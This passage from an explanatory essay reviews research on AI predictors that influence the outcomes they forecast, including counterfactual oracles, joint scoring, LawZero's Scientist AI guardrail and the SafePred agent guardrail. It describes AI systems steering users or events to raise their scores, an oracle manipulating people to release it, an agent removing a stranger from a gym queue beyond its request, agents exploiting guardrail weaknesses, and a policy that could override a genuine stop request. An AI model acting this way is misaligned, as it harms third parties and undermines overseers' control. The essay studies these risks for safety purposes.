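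Another test had a learner play a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Yet when they used a common method called Q-learning, with no population of learners, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate in the same rounds in which it was rewarded for cooperating earlier, and it credited that reward to its current move. Developers can evidently create an incentive to influence the future even when they try to train a system to ignore the future.

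Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Across 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This fits the worry that steering grows with capability, although the researchers had built the users' changes into the simulation.

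One remedy was to move the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited another learner. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the two simple tests but worked poorly in the recommender.

Later work has added a good deal of theory and some simulations, but much less evidence about modern forecasting models. Han and colleagues measured whether live training improved their models' forecasts, but didn't test whether a model would learn to influence events if it could. Researchers could test this directly by publishing a model's forecasts to some groups of readers but not others, training the model on the results, and checking whether the published forecasts became more extreme.

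Training on an archive may not settle the matter either, since a model can learn a broader aim than its developers intended. If a forecasting model came to seek high scores, as o3 increasingly did in Højmark and colleagues' study, it might look for new ways to get them once its forecasts had readers. Developers sometimes tell models to aim for high scores. For example, the test instructions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describe the Brier score and add, "YOU HAVE TO MAXIMIZE YOUR SCORE". That is harmless when the answers are already fixed, but a capable model given the same instruction while forecasting for the newspaper could work out that announcing the bank run would improve its score.

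## Can a predictor be built with no stake in the outcome?

The newspaper's AI gained from announcing a bank run because its forecast changed what readers did, and its score depended on what they did. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove that gain while keeping the forecasts. A "counterfactual oracle" is scored only on answers that nobody reads. Joint scoring rules make predictors compete, so that none of them gains from a more predictable world. LawZero's Scientist AI keeps the effects of forecasts out of training.

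### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which a superintelligent oracle gets the highest possible reward for escaping from its computer, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. An oracle that maximises its reward will give such an answer. The owners could remove the motive by switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, but then it would have no reason to answer well.

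The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem with a random draw. Someone asks a question whose answer a machine can check later, such as a company's share price in three months. After the oracle answers, the draw decides whether anyone will read the answer. Usually people do read it, but only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and its owners have switched it off. Occasionally, nobody ever reads it, and an automated system waits three months, looks up the price and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

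Let o be the answer, F the outcome and S the scoring rule, and let I equal 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o).

An answer can influence people only if they read it. In that case I is 0, and the oracle gets no reward whatever they do. If I is 1, nobody has read the answer, so it can't affect F. The oracle is then like a weather forecaster, whose forecast can't change the weather, and it scores best by reporting what it expects to happen if its answer stays hidden.

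The answer may therefore be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company's profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the right hidden prediction is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but the scoring did not reward the network for finding it.

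A forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it is sometimes the more useful one. On the imaginary ward, where 40% of a group of patients deteriorate without an alert and 20% with one, a counterfactual oracle would forecast 40%. Once the staff responded, that would be 20 points too high, but it would still be the correct figure for what would happen if they did nothing. Such a forecast is less useful to the newspaper's readers. If the bank had a 70% chance of a run without any forecast, the oracle would report 70%, and publishing that figure would raise the risk to 71.8%. Depositors would face the higher risk even though the oracle gains nothing from it.

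Training also takes many questions, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, 10,000 scored answers require about a million questions. The hospital would have to withhold the forecast for some patients, and 40% of those in this group would deteriorate. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone gives the treatment when the draw hides the answer, because otherwise there is no outcome to score.

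The owners also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle after the draw hides the first one's answer. If the first oracle can anticipate this, its best answer describes a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Two oracles could then support each other's manipulation, and the guarantee would fail.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which may only choose from a short list of answers that its owners consider safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to let it out, but it still has an incentive to steer the outcome. The newspaper's AI caused a bank run by publishing a single number. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking such an oracle any question where naming an unlikely outcome could make that outcome likely.

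### Setting predictors against each other

Forecasting the result of each possible action separately doesn't remove the incentive to mislead. In the hospital example, where treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%, the forecaster scored better by understating A. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure the decision-maker always chooses the best action.

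*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids this result by using at least two predictors. Each predictor's reward is its accuracy score minus the others' average score, so the rewards always add up to zero. The decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. The table applies this to the hospital, assuming both predictors correctly give treatment B a 25% chance.

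| Forecasts for treatment A | Treatment used | Average squared errors | Advantage of the more accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% (honest) | A | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 |
| Both say 20% | B | 0.19 and 0.19 | 0 |
| One says 50%, the other 20% | A | 0.25 and 0.34 | 0.09 |

A single forecaster would prefer the second row to the first because its error is smaller. Under joint scoring, both rows score zero, because an easier question helps each predictor and its rival equally. Honesty is stable, but if both predictors understate A, the lie is unstable because either one can gain 0.09 by telling the truth. Hudson also proved that no other kind of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike and all predictors alike can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentive by accident.

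Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The decision-maker usually chose the action that looked best based on the forecasts, and the training deliberately rewarded models for influencing that choice. Models trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. However, their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both accuracy and results kept rising.

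In another test, Hudson tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. Jointly scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced steering faster and further than training in which forecasts had no effect on the decision. This suggests that switching a steering model to historical data isn't the best remedy, though the evidence comes from a toy environment.

The main theorems assume that all the predictors have the same information. Without that assumption, lying can again give a predictor an advantage. Suppose that in the hospital example one predictor knows the true rates, the other knows nothing and always predicts 50%, and the hospital averages their forecasts. If the informed predictor is honest, the hospital uses A and neither predictor has an advantage. If it instead forecasts 20% for A, the average for A falls to 35%, below the 37.5% for B. The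 hospital then switches to B, where the informed predictor beats the other by 0.06. Using two copies of one model reduces this problem, and Hudson's simulated models stayed honest when their forecasts differed slightly, but there is no proof for the general case.

The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks about restaurants without saying what they would order. A predictor could still influence the choice of dish by forecasting that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which might lead them to order something cheap. A longer list leaves less room for this, and the number of comparisons grows slowly, to about ten for a thousand actions. But someone has to write the list, and a newspaper with millions of readers can't list everything those readers might do.

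### How Scientist AI would learn

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more ambitious design, a general predictor that never develops goals. The paper's lead author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. Its argument is theoretical, and LawZero has yet to finish the system.

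An ordinary language model learns to continue what people write, including their lies, plans and pleas for their own survival. LawZero would first convert every item in the training text into either a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would be recorded as facts. Everything else would be recorded as a claim that someone made, with the source, place and date. For example, the false statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become the true statement that the Flat Earth Society said so in 2025. In a hospital, a reading from a heart monitor would be a fact, while a doctor's diagnosis would be a claim.

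The predictor must then explain why people made these claims. Whenever a record says that someone claimed X, a component called the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes, and the predictor must assign it a probability. A single fact can explain what thousands of unrelated sources wrote, so the predictor should learn to rely on facts when they are the best explanation. Users can then ask whether X is true instead of what a person would say about X. The predictor also treats a writer's wish to stay alive as something to explain, so it has less reason to imitate that wish.

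The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by weighting each available explanation by its initial plausibility and how well it accounts for the data. Suppose two explanations of a bank's condition start out equally plausible, and the bank's records are four times as likely under one as under the other. Their weights become 80% and 20%. If they imply a 10% and a 60% chance of a run, the posterior probability of a run is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The posterior depends only on the data and the starting weights, not on which outcome anyone prefers. Nobody can calculate it exactly for questions about the whole world, so the predictor can only approximate it.

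Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers never reward, rank or select a predictor for what its answers cause. They can't choose between versions based on how accurate their predictions are after release. The data stay fixed during a training run, but developers may add later events for a new run. Scientist AI can forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks, but its training never rewards it for causing those effects.

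The rule covers what developers do, but customers' choices can also favor predictors that steer events. If banks and newspapers bought whichever predictor had the best record, predictors that happened to make events more predictable would spread, even if every developer followed the rule. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways steering could arise.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. If certain futures were equally likely beforehand, the training process must treat a predictor the same as a copy with those futures swapped. Their example is a marker that moves left or right along a number line, where any published forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. A predictor with a goal could move the marker to +10 by forecasting steps to the right whenever it was below 10 and to the left whenever it was above. A predictor that treats left and right as mirror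 images can't do this, because it must pull equally towards −10. But it could still hold the marker near 0, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry doesn't prevent this.

### The guardrail

A predictor with no goals will answer a poisoner as readily as a doctor, so Scientist AI needs a guardrail that blocks an answer when the predicted risk of harm is too high. The designers first specify a harmful event. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail has the predictor estimate the probability of that event both with and without the answer. If answering would raise the probability by too much, the guardrail blocks the answer.

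In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, someone asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also forecasts a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. Bengio and colleagues measure how much answering would raise the log-odds of harm, which is the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the risk without an answer were 1%, a rise to 30% would multiply the odds by about 42.

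In this comparison, withholding an answer counts as the safe choice. On the imaginary ward, withholding an answer means that no alert goes out and twice as many patients deteriorate. Bengio and colleagues say that situations in which withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

### What the theorem proves

The guardrail relies on the same predictor that produced the answer, so a predictor with a hidden goal could underestimate the harm from exactly the answers that served that goal. The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces such a predictor. In the theorem, a predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event, compared with never answering, by more than a limit the designers set.

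The proof sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by training error, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when developers set the network's values at random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

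If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1 and therefore useless. The bound holds because the share of dangerous predictors within each band can't exceed C × R, so the average over all the bands can't either. The argument therefore depends on whether C and R are small.

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
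| The posterior treats equally likely futures alike | Proved |
| The bound holds if training can't enrich any band by more than C | Proved |
| R is small for realistic harms | Argued informally |
| C is small because training contains no signal about consequences | Argued informally |
| The predictor approaches the posterior with enough computing power | Assumed |
| Marked text gives statements their intended meaning | Assumed |
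| The posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on the predictor, several interacting predictors | Excluded |

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

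But the number is this small only if the mistakes are independent. A network that had failed to learn what slow manipulation looks like could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason, and the share might then be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. According to the paper's appendix, the protection can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the network can vary without losing much accuracy.

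The argument for a small C is more persuasive, and *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) uses an example from the board game Go to show why it is needed. If only one move in a hundred is good at each of 100 turns, a random player has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of playing well throughout. Yet developers routinely train programs that do so by rewarding them for winning. Training can therefore produce even very rare behaviour if progress towards that behaviour is rewarded. Consequence-invariance removes any direct reward for becoming dangerous, which leaves only accidental connections between accuracy and danger.

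Nobody can calculate C or R for a real network. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The theorem doesn't cover errors due to too little data or computing power, which matters for everyday uses. Most of the harm from a hospital score, for example, comes from ordinary errors, such as the patients it misses. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so a hazard that the data don't reveal wouldn't count. A regulator who accepted the whole argument would have good reason to worry less about hidden goals, but would still have to test the forecasts.

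### Objections and replies

Even if training never rewards a goal, part of the network might come to pursue one by accident, like the planning cluster in the Predict-O-Matic story. Researchers call such a part an inner optimiser. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would either show up in the explanations the system must give for its forecasts or have to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which reduces accuracy and is rare at any given level of error. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder.

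The reply is weakest if planning helps a network predict. A network that forecasts the behaviour of companies, armies and criminals may need something like a planner inside it, and training would then favour such networks because they predict more accurately. In the theorem's terms, C could be large. Only experiments could settle whether it is, and the paper proposes some, such as checking whether the signals that guide training also happen to identify predictors with dangerous habits.

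A capable network might also contain knowledge that its outputs don't reflect, and getting that knowledge out is a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bengio accepts that his approach doesn't fully solve it. But he argues that, with enough data and computing power, the system should rarely be confident about something the posterior leaves in doubt, even if it sometimes outputs "unknown" when it contains the answer. That may be enough for safety if the guardrail treats doubt as danger, although such a guardrail could also block many harmless answers.

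The paper also specifies what the text-marking step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Developers would have to sort an enormous amount of text into facts and claims automatically. They can't avoid this work by starting from an existing language model, because the guarantees apply only to a predictor trained entirely on marked text. The paper responds that the sorting can be cautious and treat anything doubtful as a claim. But then little text outside mathematics and science would be marked as fact, and the predictor would have to learn what "X is true" means in politics or medicine mostly from claims.

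Bengio said the hardest part of the programme might be the risk that the meaning of these statements could drift during training. He suggested checking them against the meanings that an ordinary language model gives them. An audience member raised the possibility that attackers would plant false text. Scientist AI should record such text only as something a source said, which limits the damage, but the paper doesn't rule out attacks on the sorting step.

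In the comments on a LessWrong summary of the 2025 proposal, also titled *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic liked the direction but thought the proposal drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player once someone plays its top-rated moves. Another commenter replied that training matters more than labels, and that it is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes, the longer the period over which it measures them, and the more closely the system interacts with the world during training. This is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals, but however the chess program was trained, it still becomes a player when someone follows its ratings.

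The critic also argued that several models of the world might fit the data equally well, each giving a consistent set of answers, and that a superintelligent system could choose between them undetected. The exact posterior rules this out because it averages over all the explanations in proportion to their weights. But an imperfect approximation leaves some choice, so the safety argument again depends on how rare harmful approximations are.

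### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

The summary of the 2025 proposal suggested that Scientist AI could make forecasts as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. The counterfactual oracle uses the same approach, and Scientist AI's forecasts can be wrong for the same reason. The later design treats publication as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate. The scaffold can query the predictor for the probability of a bank run if the newspaper published a forecast of 10%, then 20%, and so on. Each answer is an ordinary forecast, and training gives the predictor no reason to favour one published figure over another.

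These answers may be hard to get right because nobody has data on what readers would do after most of the forecasts a newspaper might publish. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering such questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases to the training data in which forecasts affect outcomes.

Suppose the predictor gets them all right. For the bank, it reports that a forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would prove accurate if published. This description is complete and honest, but the newspaper can print only one figure. Across 1,000 such banks, the scaffold's choice of figure determines whether about 100, 600 or 900 suffer a run.

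All three forecasts are accurate, so the scaffold must choose between them on other grounds. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit, and they allow it to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. For a sound bank, that is 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing without regard to consequences, such as by picking the forecast that commits least to any particular future. Here that would be 60%, the figure closest to even odds. Ignoring consequences also keeps goals out of the scaffold, but about 500 more banks would suffer a run than at 10%, which few depositors would accept.

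Sometimes no forecast would come true. The paper then allows the scaffold to publish the forecast with the smallest error, but this rule can determine what happens to patients. On the imaginary ward, a forecast of 30% or more triggers an alert. Suppose the alert lowers the risk of deterioration from 40% to 15%. A forecast of 30% would then miss by 15 points, while a forecast of 29.9% would trigger no alert and miss by only 10.1. The scaffold would publish 29.9%, and 40% of the patients would deteriorate. If the alert lowered the risk only to 25%, a forecast of 30% would miss by 5 points, so the scaffold would publish it and trigger the alert. Unless another criterion overrides it, the rule would thus withhold the more effective alert.

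Choosing the least harmful forecast works well when people agree on what counts as harm, but in an election they may not. Suppose supporters of either candidate would stay at home if a forecast showed their side well behind, so that a forecast of victory for either one would come true. The measured effects of forecasts on turnout suggest this would rarely happen, but if it did, the scaffold's criterion would determine who won. The scaffold could instead publish nothing, which is probably the best rule for elections. Publishing nothing would also have consequences, because voters would follow whatever polls and market prices they could find, but the developer would no longer be choosing between the candidates.

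Unlike a hidden goal, the scaffold's criteria are written in ordinary code that an inspector can read. But the inspector has to know to look there, because tests of the predictor alone would show accurate forecasts and no sign of a preference, whether the scaffold was written to protect depositors or to profit from the banks' collapse.

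## Does a predictor stay a predictor once it is in use?

A predictor has few ways to affect the world if its scaffold, the software built around it, is only allowed to publish forecasts. If the scaffold is also allowed to send messages, place orders or run commands, a few more lines of code turn the same predictor into an agent.

### A debt collector's loop

Suppose a company wants a customer to pay an overdue bill. A language model drafts three messages, and a predictor estimates what would happen if the company sent each one.

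| Possible message | Customer pays within 30 days | Customer pays and is still a customer next year |
|---|---|---|
| Polite reminder | 30% | 25% |
| Offer of instalments | 45% | 40% |
| Threat to tell the customer's employer | 60% | 10% |

Ordinary code does the rest. It lists the possible messages, asks the predictor how likely each one is to get the bill paid within 30 days, and sends the one with the highest probability. Then it waits for a reply, adds the reply to the record and starts again. If s is the situation, A the list of possible actions, G the goal and Q the predictor's probability, the code carries out the action a in A with the highest value of

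Q(G | s, a).

In this example it sends the threat, even if every estimate is honest and the predictor gains nothing.

The goal is in the code, specifically in the choice of G and the rule that picks the highest number. If a programmer changes G from the table's middle column to its right-hand column, the company offers instalments instead. Testing the predictor alone wouldn't reveal this change, just as it wouldn't with the scaffold that chose the newspaper's forecast.

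This separation lets programmers turn an agent into a tool, which Karnofsky found reassuring in a passage quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It also lets a customer turn a tool into an agent just as easily.

Three of the four reasons for lighter oversight don't apply to the debt collector's system, because it can act, nobody reads the forecast before the message goes out, and an error reaches the customer at once. The fourth reason, which concerns training, still applies. Training that ignores consequences gives a predictor no incentive to exaggerate how well threats work. That is a benefit, but it doesn't prevent the threat from reaching the customer.

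The loop also makes the predictor's errors matter more. Suppose 100 messages each have a true 50% chance of success, and the forecasts are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest forecast will typically be about 75%, and the loop will pick that message even though it is no better than the others. Similarly, a loop that picks the action with the lowest predicted harm will tend to pick one whose danger the predictor has underestimated.

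Another problem with longer plans is that the best one may involve letting the AI act. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources its owner controls. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be more effective than any of the others. The tool could therefore recommend that it be allowed to act simply by answering the question correctly, without any wish for power.

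### Why companies add the loop

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that companies will keep making this change, for two reasons.

Money is one reason a predictor may not stay a predictor. People want results more than advice, and a person who approves each step slows the work down. If the software and the person each take a minute, even infinitely fast software can only halve the total time unless the person is removed. The person may also stop contributing anything useful. Branwen writes that in "advanced chess", where people played with the help of programs, human mistakes increasingly decided games by about 2007, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

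The other reason is that agents may learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a researcher wants to find the dose at which a drug starts to work, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing doses at random takes on the order of a thousand trials, while testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes about ten. Branwen also cites AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

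By late 2026, the economic argument had held up well for general-purpose assistants. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, describe a move from chatbots that answer questions one step at a time to agents that are given a goal and work out how to reach it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, gives the same explanation as Branwen, that users want agents and companies profit from making them. Neither source measures how much more companies earn from agents.

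Lu and Bengio also retell a case that ABC News reported in Australia. A man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. He had asked what was possible, and a system that could only predict could have answered him but couldn't have removed anyone from the list.

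The pressure isn't equally strong everywhere. The Epic index still sends its score to hospital staff, and Wisconsin's dropout system only produced scores for 11 years. Branwen acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the change.

The evidence for the argument about learning is more mixed. Today's agents are first trained to predict a fixed collection of text, and Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that this stage of training works better than reinforcement learning. But his interviewer recalled that a year or two earlier, very knowledgeable models had struggled to navigate a web page and needed a lot of extra training to become good at useful actions. Models seem to have gained much of their knowledge from prediction and much of their skill at acting from practice. Bengio thinks a predictor could learn that skill from records of what other agents did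 and what happened next, but LawZero has not yet shown this.

### Bengio's plan for guardrails and agents

In an interview recorded in April 2026, Wiblin said the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had long been that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio replied that an honest predictor could first guard other companies' agents and later become a capable agent itself.

In the first stage, Scientist AI's guardrail would check actions proposed by a company's existing agent instead of Scientist AI's own answers. Bengio considers current monitors inadequate for this job because a small classifier may be less intelligent than the agent and fail to detect its deception, while a full-sized language model may itself be dishonest. He also accepts that a guardrail is no longer a pure predictor, because blocking an action is a decision with a purpose.

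In the second stage, one network estimates both how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. The scaffold combines the estimates. Lu and Bengio give the example of a software patch. Suppose patch A has a 90% chance of repairing a flaw and a 6% chance of interrupting an essential service, while patch B has chances of 80% and 1%. The code installs B if the limit on the risk of interruption is 2%, and A if the limit is 10%. An auditor can read the goal and the limit in the code but can't tell from them which actions the system will find.

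Bengio wants to train both parts together because an agent trained separately could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful proposals. If an agent can make 100 such proposals and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that had learned where the guardrail was weak would need fewer attempts. In Bengio's design, training wouldn't push the system toward actions whose harm estimates are unreliable. The predictor would also report its confidence in each estimate, so the scaffold could reject actions whose harm the predictor can't estimate well.

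Most of this plan is still only a proposal.

| Part of the plan | Status |
|---|---|
| Limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor | Proved, given assumptions that remain untested |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail for existing agents | Proposed |
| Existing language model made more honest by further training | Early experiments, without the mathematical guarantee |
| Agent built on the predictor, with a similar guarantee | Proposed |
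| Guardrail that uses an ordinary language model's forecasts | Built and tested by other researchers |

In April, Bengio said that the mathematics behind the predictor could also cover an agent, but the theorem he and his colleagues published in July doesn't cover one. They note that an agent would also need a cautious default action for when its proposed action looks too risky. Stopping isn't always a safe default, since an agent that stops halfway through installing a patch may leave the service broken. Somebody therefore has to choose the default for each task.

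LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also hopes to show that further training makes an existing model more honest without making it less capable. That may be hard to measure. Bengio said that most of the openly available models his team tried scored worse on standard tests after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests.

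### A guardrail that forecasts risk

In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a predictive guardrail from ordinary language models, without Scientist AI's special training. The guardrail supervises agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In their main example, an agent trying to get a programming project running changes the computer's own version of Python. The project then works, but other programs that needed the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system. A check that considered only the immediate effect would probably approve the change.

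Before each action the agent takes, SafePred forecasts what will appear on the screen next and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It checks both forecasts against a list of written policies and uses a simple rule to turn any violations into a risk score. If the score is within a set limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, SafePred sends the agent an explanation and suggested alternatives. The agent then revises its plan and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

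The researchers tested it with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The OS-Harm test covers ordinary desktop programs, and WASP covers websites where an attacker has planted instructions. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that evaluates actions based on the current situation.

| | OS-Harm: followed the policies | OS-Harm: finished the task | WASP: followed the policies | WASP: finished the task |
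|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Safety instructions alone made the agent more careful but less useful, whereas SafePred made it both more careful and more useful. In one case, a command asked for administrator rights, and SafePred predicted that the agent was about to enter a made-up password, which could later be exposed, for example in logs. After the warning, the agent stopped and waited for a person to enter the password. But with SafePred, the average task took almost three times as long and used 86% more text than with no guardrail.

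Better forecasts probably explain only part of the improvement. When Chen and colleagues had the guardrails label recorded steps from WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Yet the agent finished 21 percentage points more of the WASP tasks with SafePred. How SafePred used its forecasts, such as to suggest another route, seems to have mattered a great deal, and a test of forecasting accuracy would not have measured this.

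The totals make the evidence about delayed harm look stronger than it is. On the 44 tasks that the researchers selected for long-term risk, the agent followed the policies in 41 without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. A language model judged compliance. The researchers also assumed that the agent wasn't malicious, so they didn't test Bengio's worry that an agent could learn to get past its guardrail.

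One example in the paper shows how much power a component that only forecasts can have. The agent had to indent nine lines of a file, but decided to give up when a planted message on the screen told it to stop at once. SafePred scored that decision as high risk, partly because stopping would leave the task unfinished, and instructed the agent to ignore the message and carry on. This was correct because the message was an attack. But one of SafePred's policies treats any action that works against the task as a violation. If the computer's owner had typed a real request to stop, the same policy would have counted against obeying it, and the outcome would have depended on whether SafePred correctly identified who wrote the message.

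### Approving a part and approving the whole

A regulator who had approved SafePred's language model as a forecaster would not have checked that policy, the risk limit, the suggestions or the agent's access to the computer. Lu and Bengio therefore treat the boundary of a safety check as relative. When someone combines a checked component with other software, the result is a new system that needs its own check.

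Approval of the whole system also no longer holds if the predictor is replaced. Chen and colleagues ran SafePred with a much smaller language model as the predictor, which they had trained on examples from OS-Harm itself. The agent then followed the policies in 94% of the OS-Harm tasks, down from 99%, and its completion rate fell from 35% to 23%, barely higher than with no guardrail.

A sequence of actions can be unsafe even if the forecast for each action is correct. Suppose a guardrail allows any action with at most a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm, and an agent takes 100 actions, each carrying exactly that risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of serious harm is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, even though the guardrail estimated every risk correctly and applied its rule every time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their design and suggest a risk budget for the whole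 sequence, with each action using up part of it.

The predictor's developer often can't make these checks, because a customer may write the loop later without telling the developer. The debt collector could buy its predictor from a company that knows nothing about the threats. European rules address systems split into parts like this, but the developer's test results would be the same whether the customer showed the forecasts to staff or acted on them automatically. Only the debt collector knows the goal, the list of messages and how often the loop runs, so a regulator would have to get this information from it.

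## Does a person between the prediction and the action make it safe?

Nobody reads the debt collector's forecasts before a message goes out, but in hospitals and courts a person usually reads the software's output before acting. The case for lighter rules on prediction and advice relies on that person refusing when the software is wrong. They may instead follow its output when other evidence should raise doubts, which is called automation bias, or ignore output that is right. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on AI tools for clinicians has had mixed results. Both failures probably contribute.

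### Clinicians who saw wrong answers

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) asked 20 radiology residents to judge 15 invented breast-imaging cases from written reports. Each report included an AI's estimate of the cancer risk, as a percentage, and a line interpreting it. In about half of the cases each resident saw, the researchers had made the estimate wrong, typically by about 40 percentage points.

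| Correct choice of what to do next | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77% | 45% |
| Early-stage residents, cancers only | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 91% | 89% |
| Advanced residents, cancers only | 88% | 96% |

The experiment had no version without AI, so the fall among the early-stage residents reflects both the help they got from right estimates and the harm from wrong ones. But wrong advice can do harm by itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy well below the level they reached without AI.

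Experience may protect people less than the table suggests. In a study that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% for very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% for inexperienced ones. The residents had seen a wrong estimate in every second case, so they had good reason to be wary. Software that a hospital buys should be wrong much less often, so its users may be less alert to its mistakes.

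Clinicians can also fail to learn from the results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to an effective drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. Whether a physician liked AI or considered it reliable made no difference. Like the police captain who sent extra patrols to random hotspots, the physicians acted on an error in a way that seemed to confirm it.

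### Judges who overrule the score

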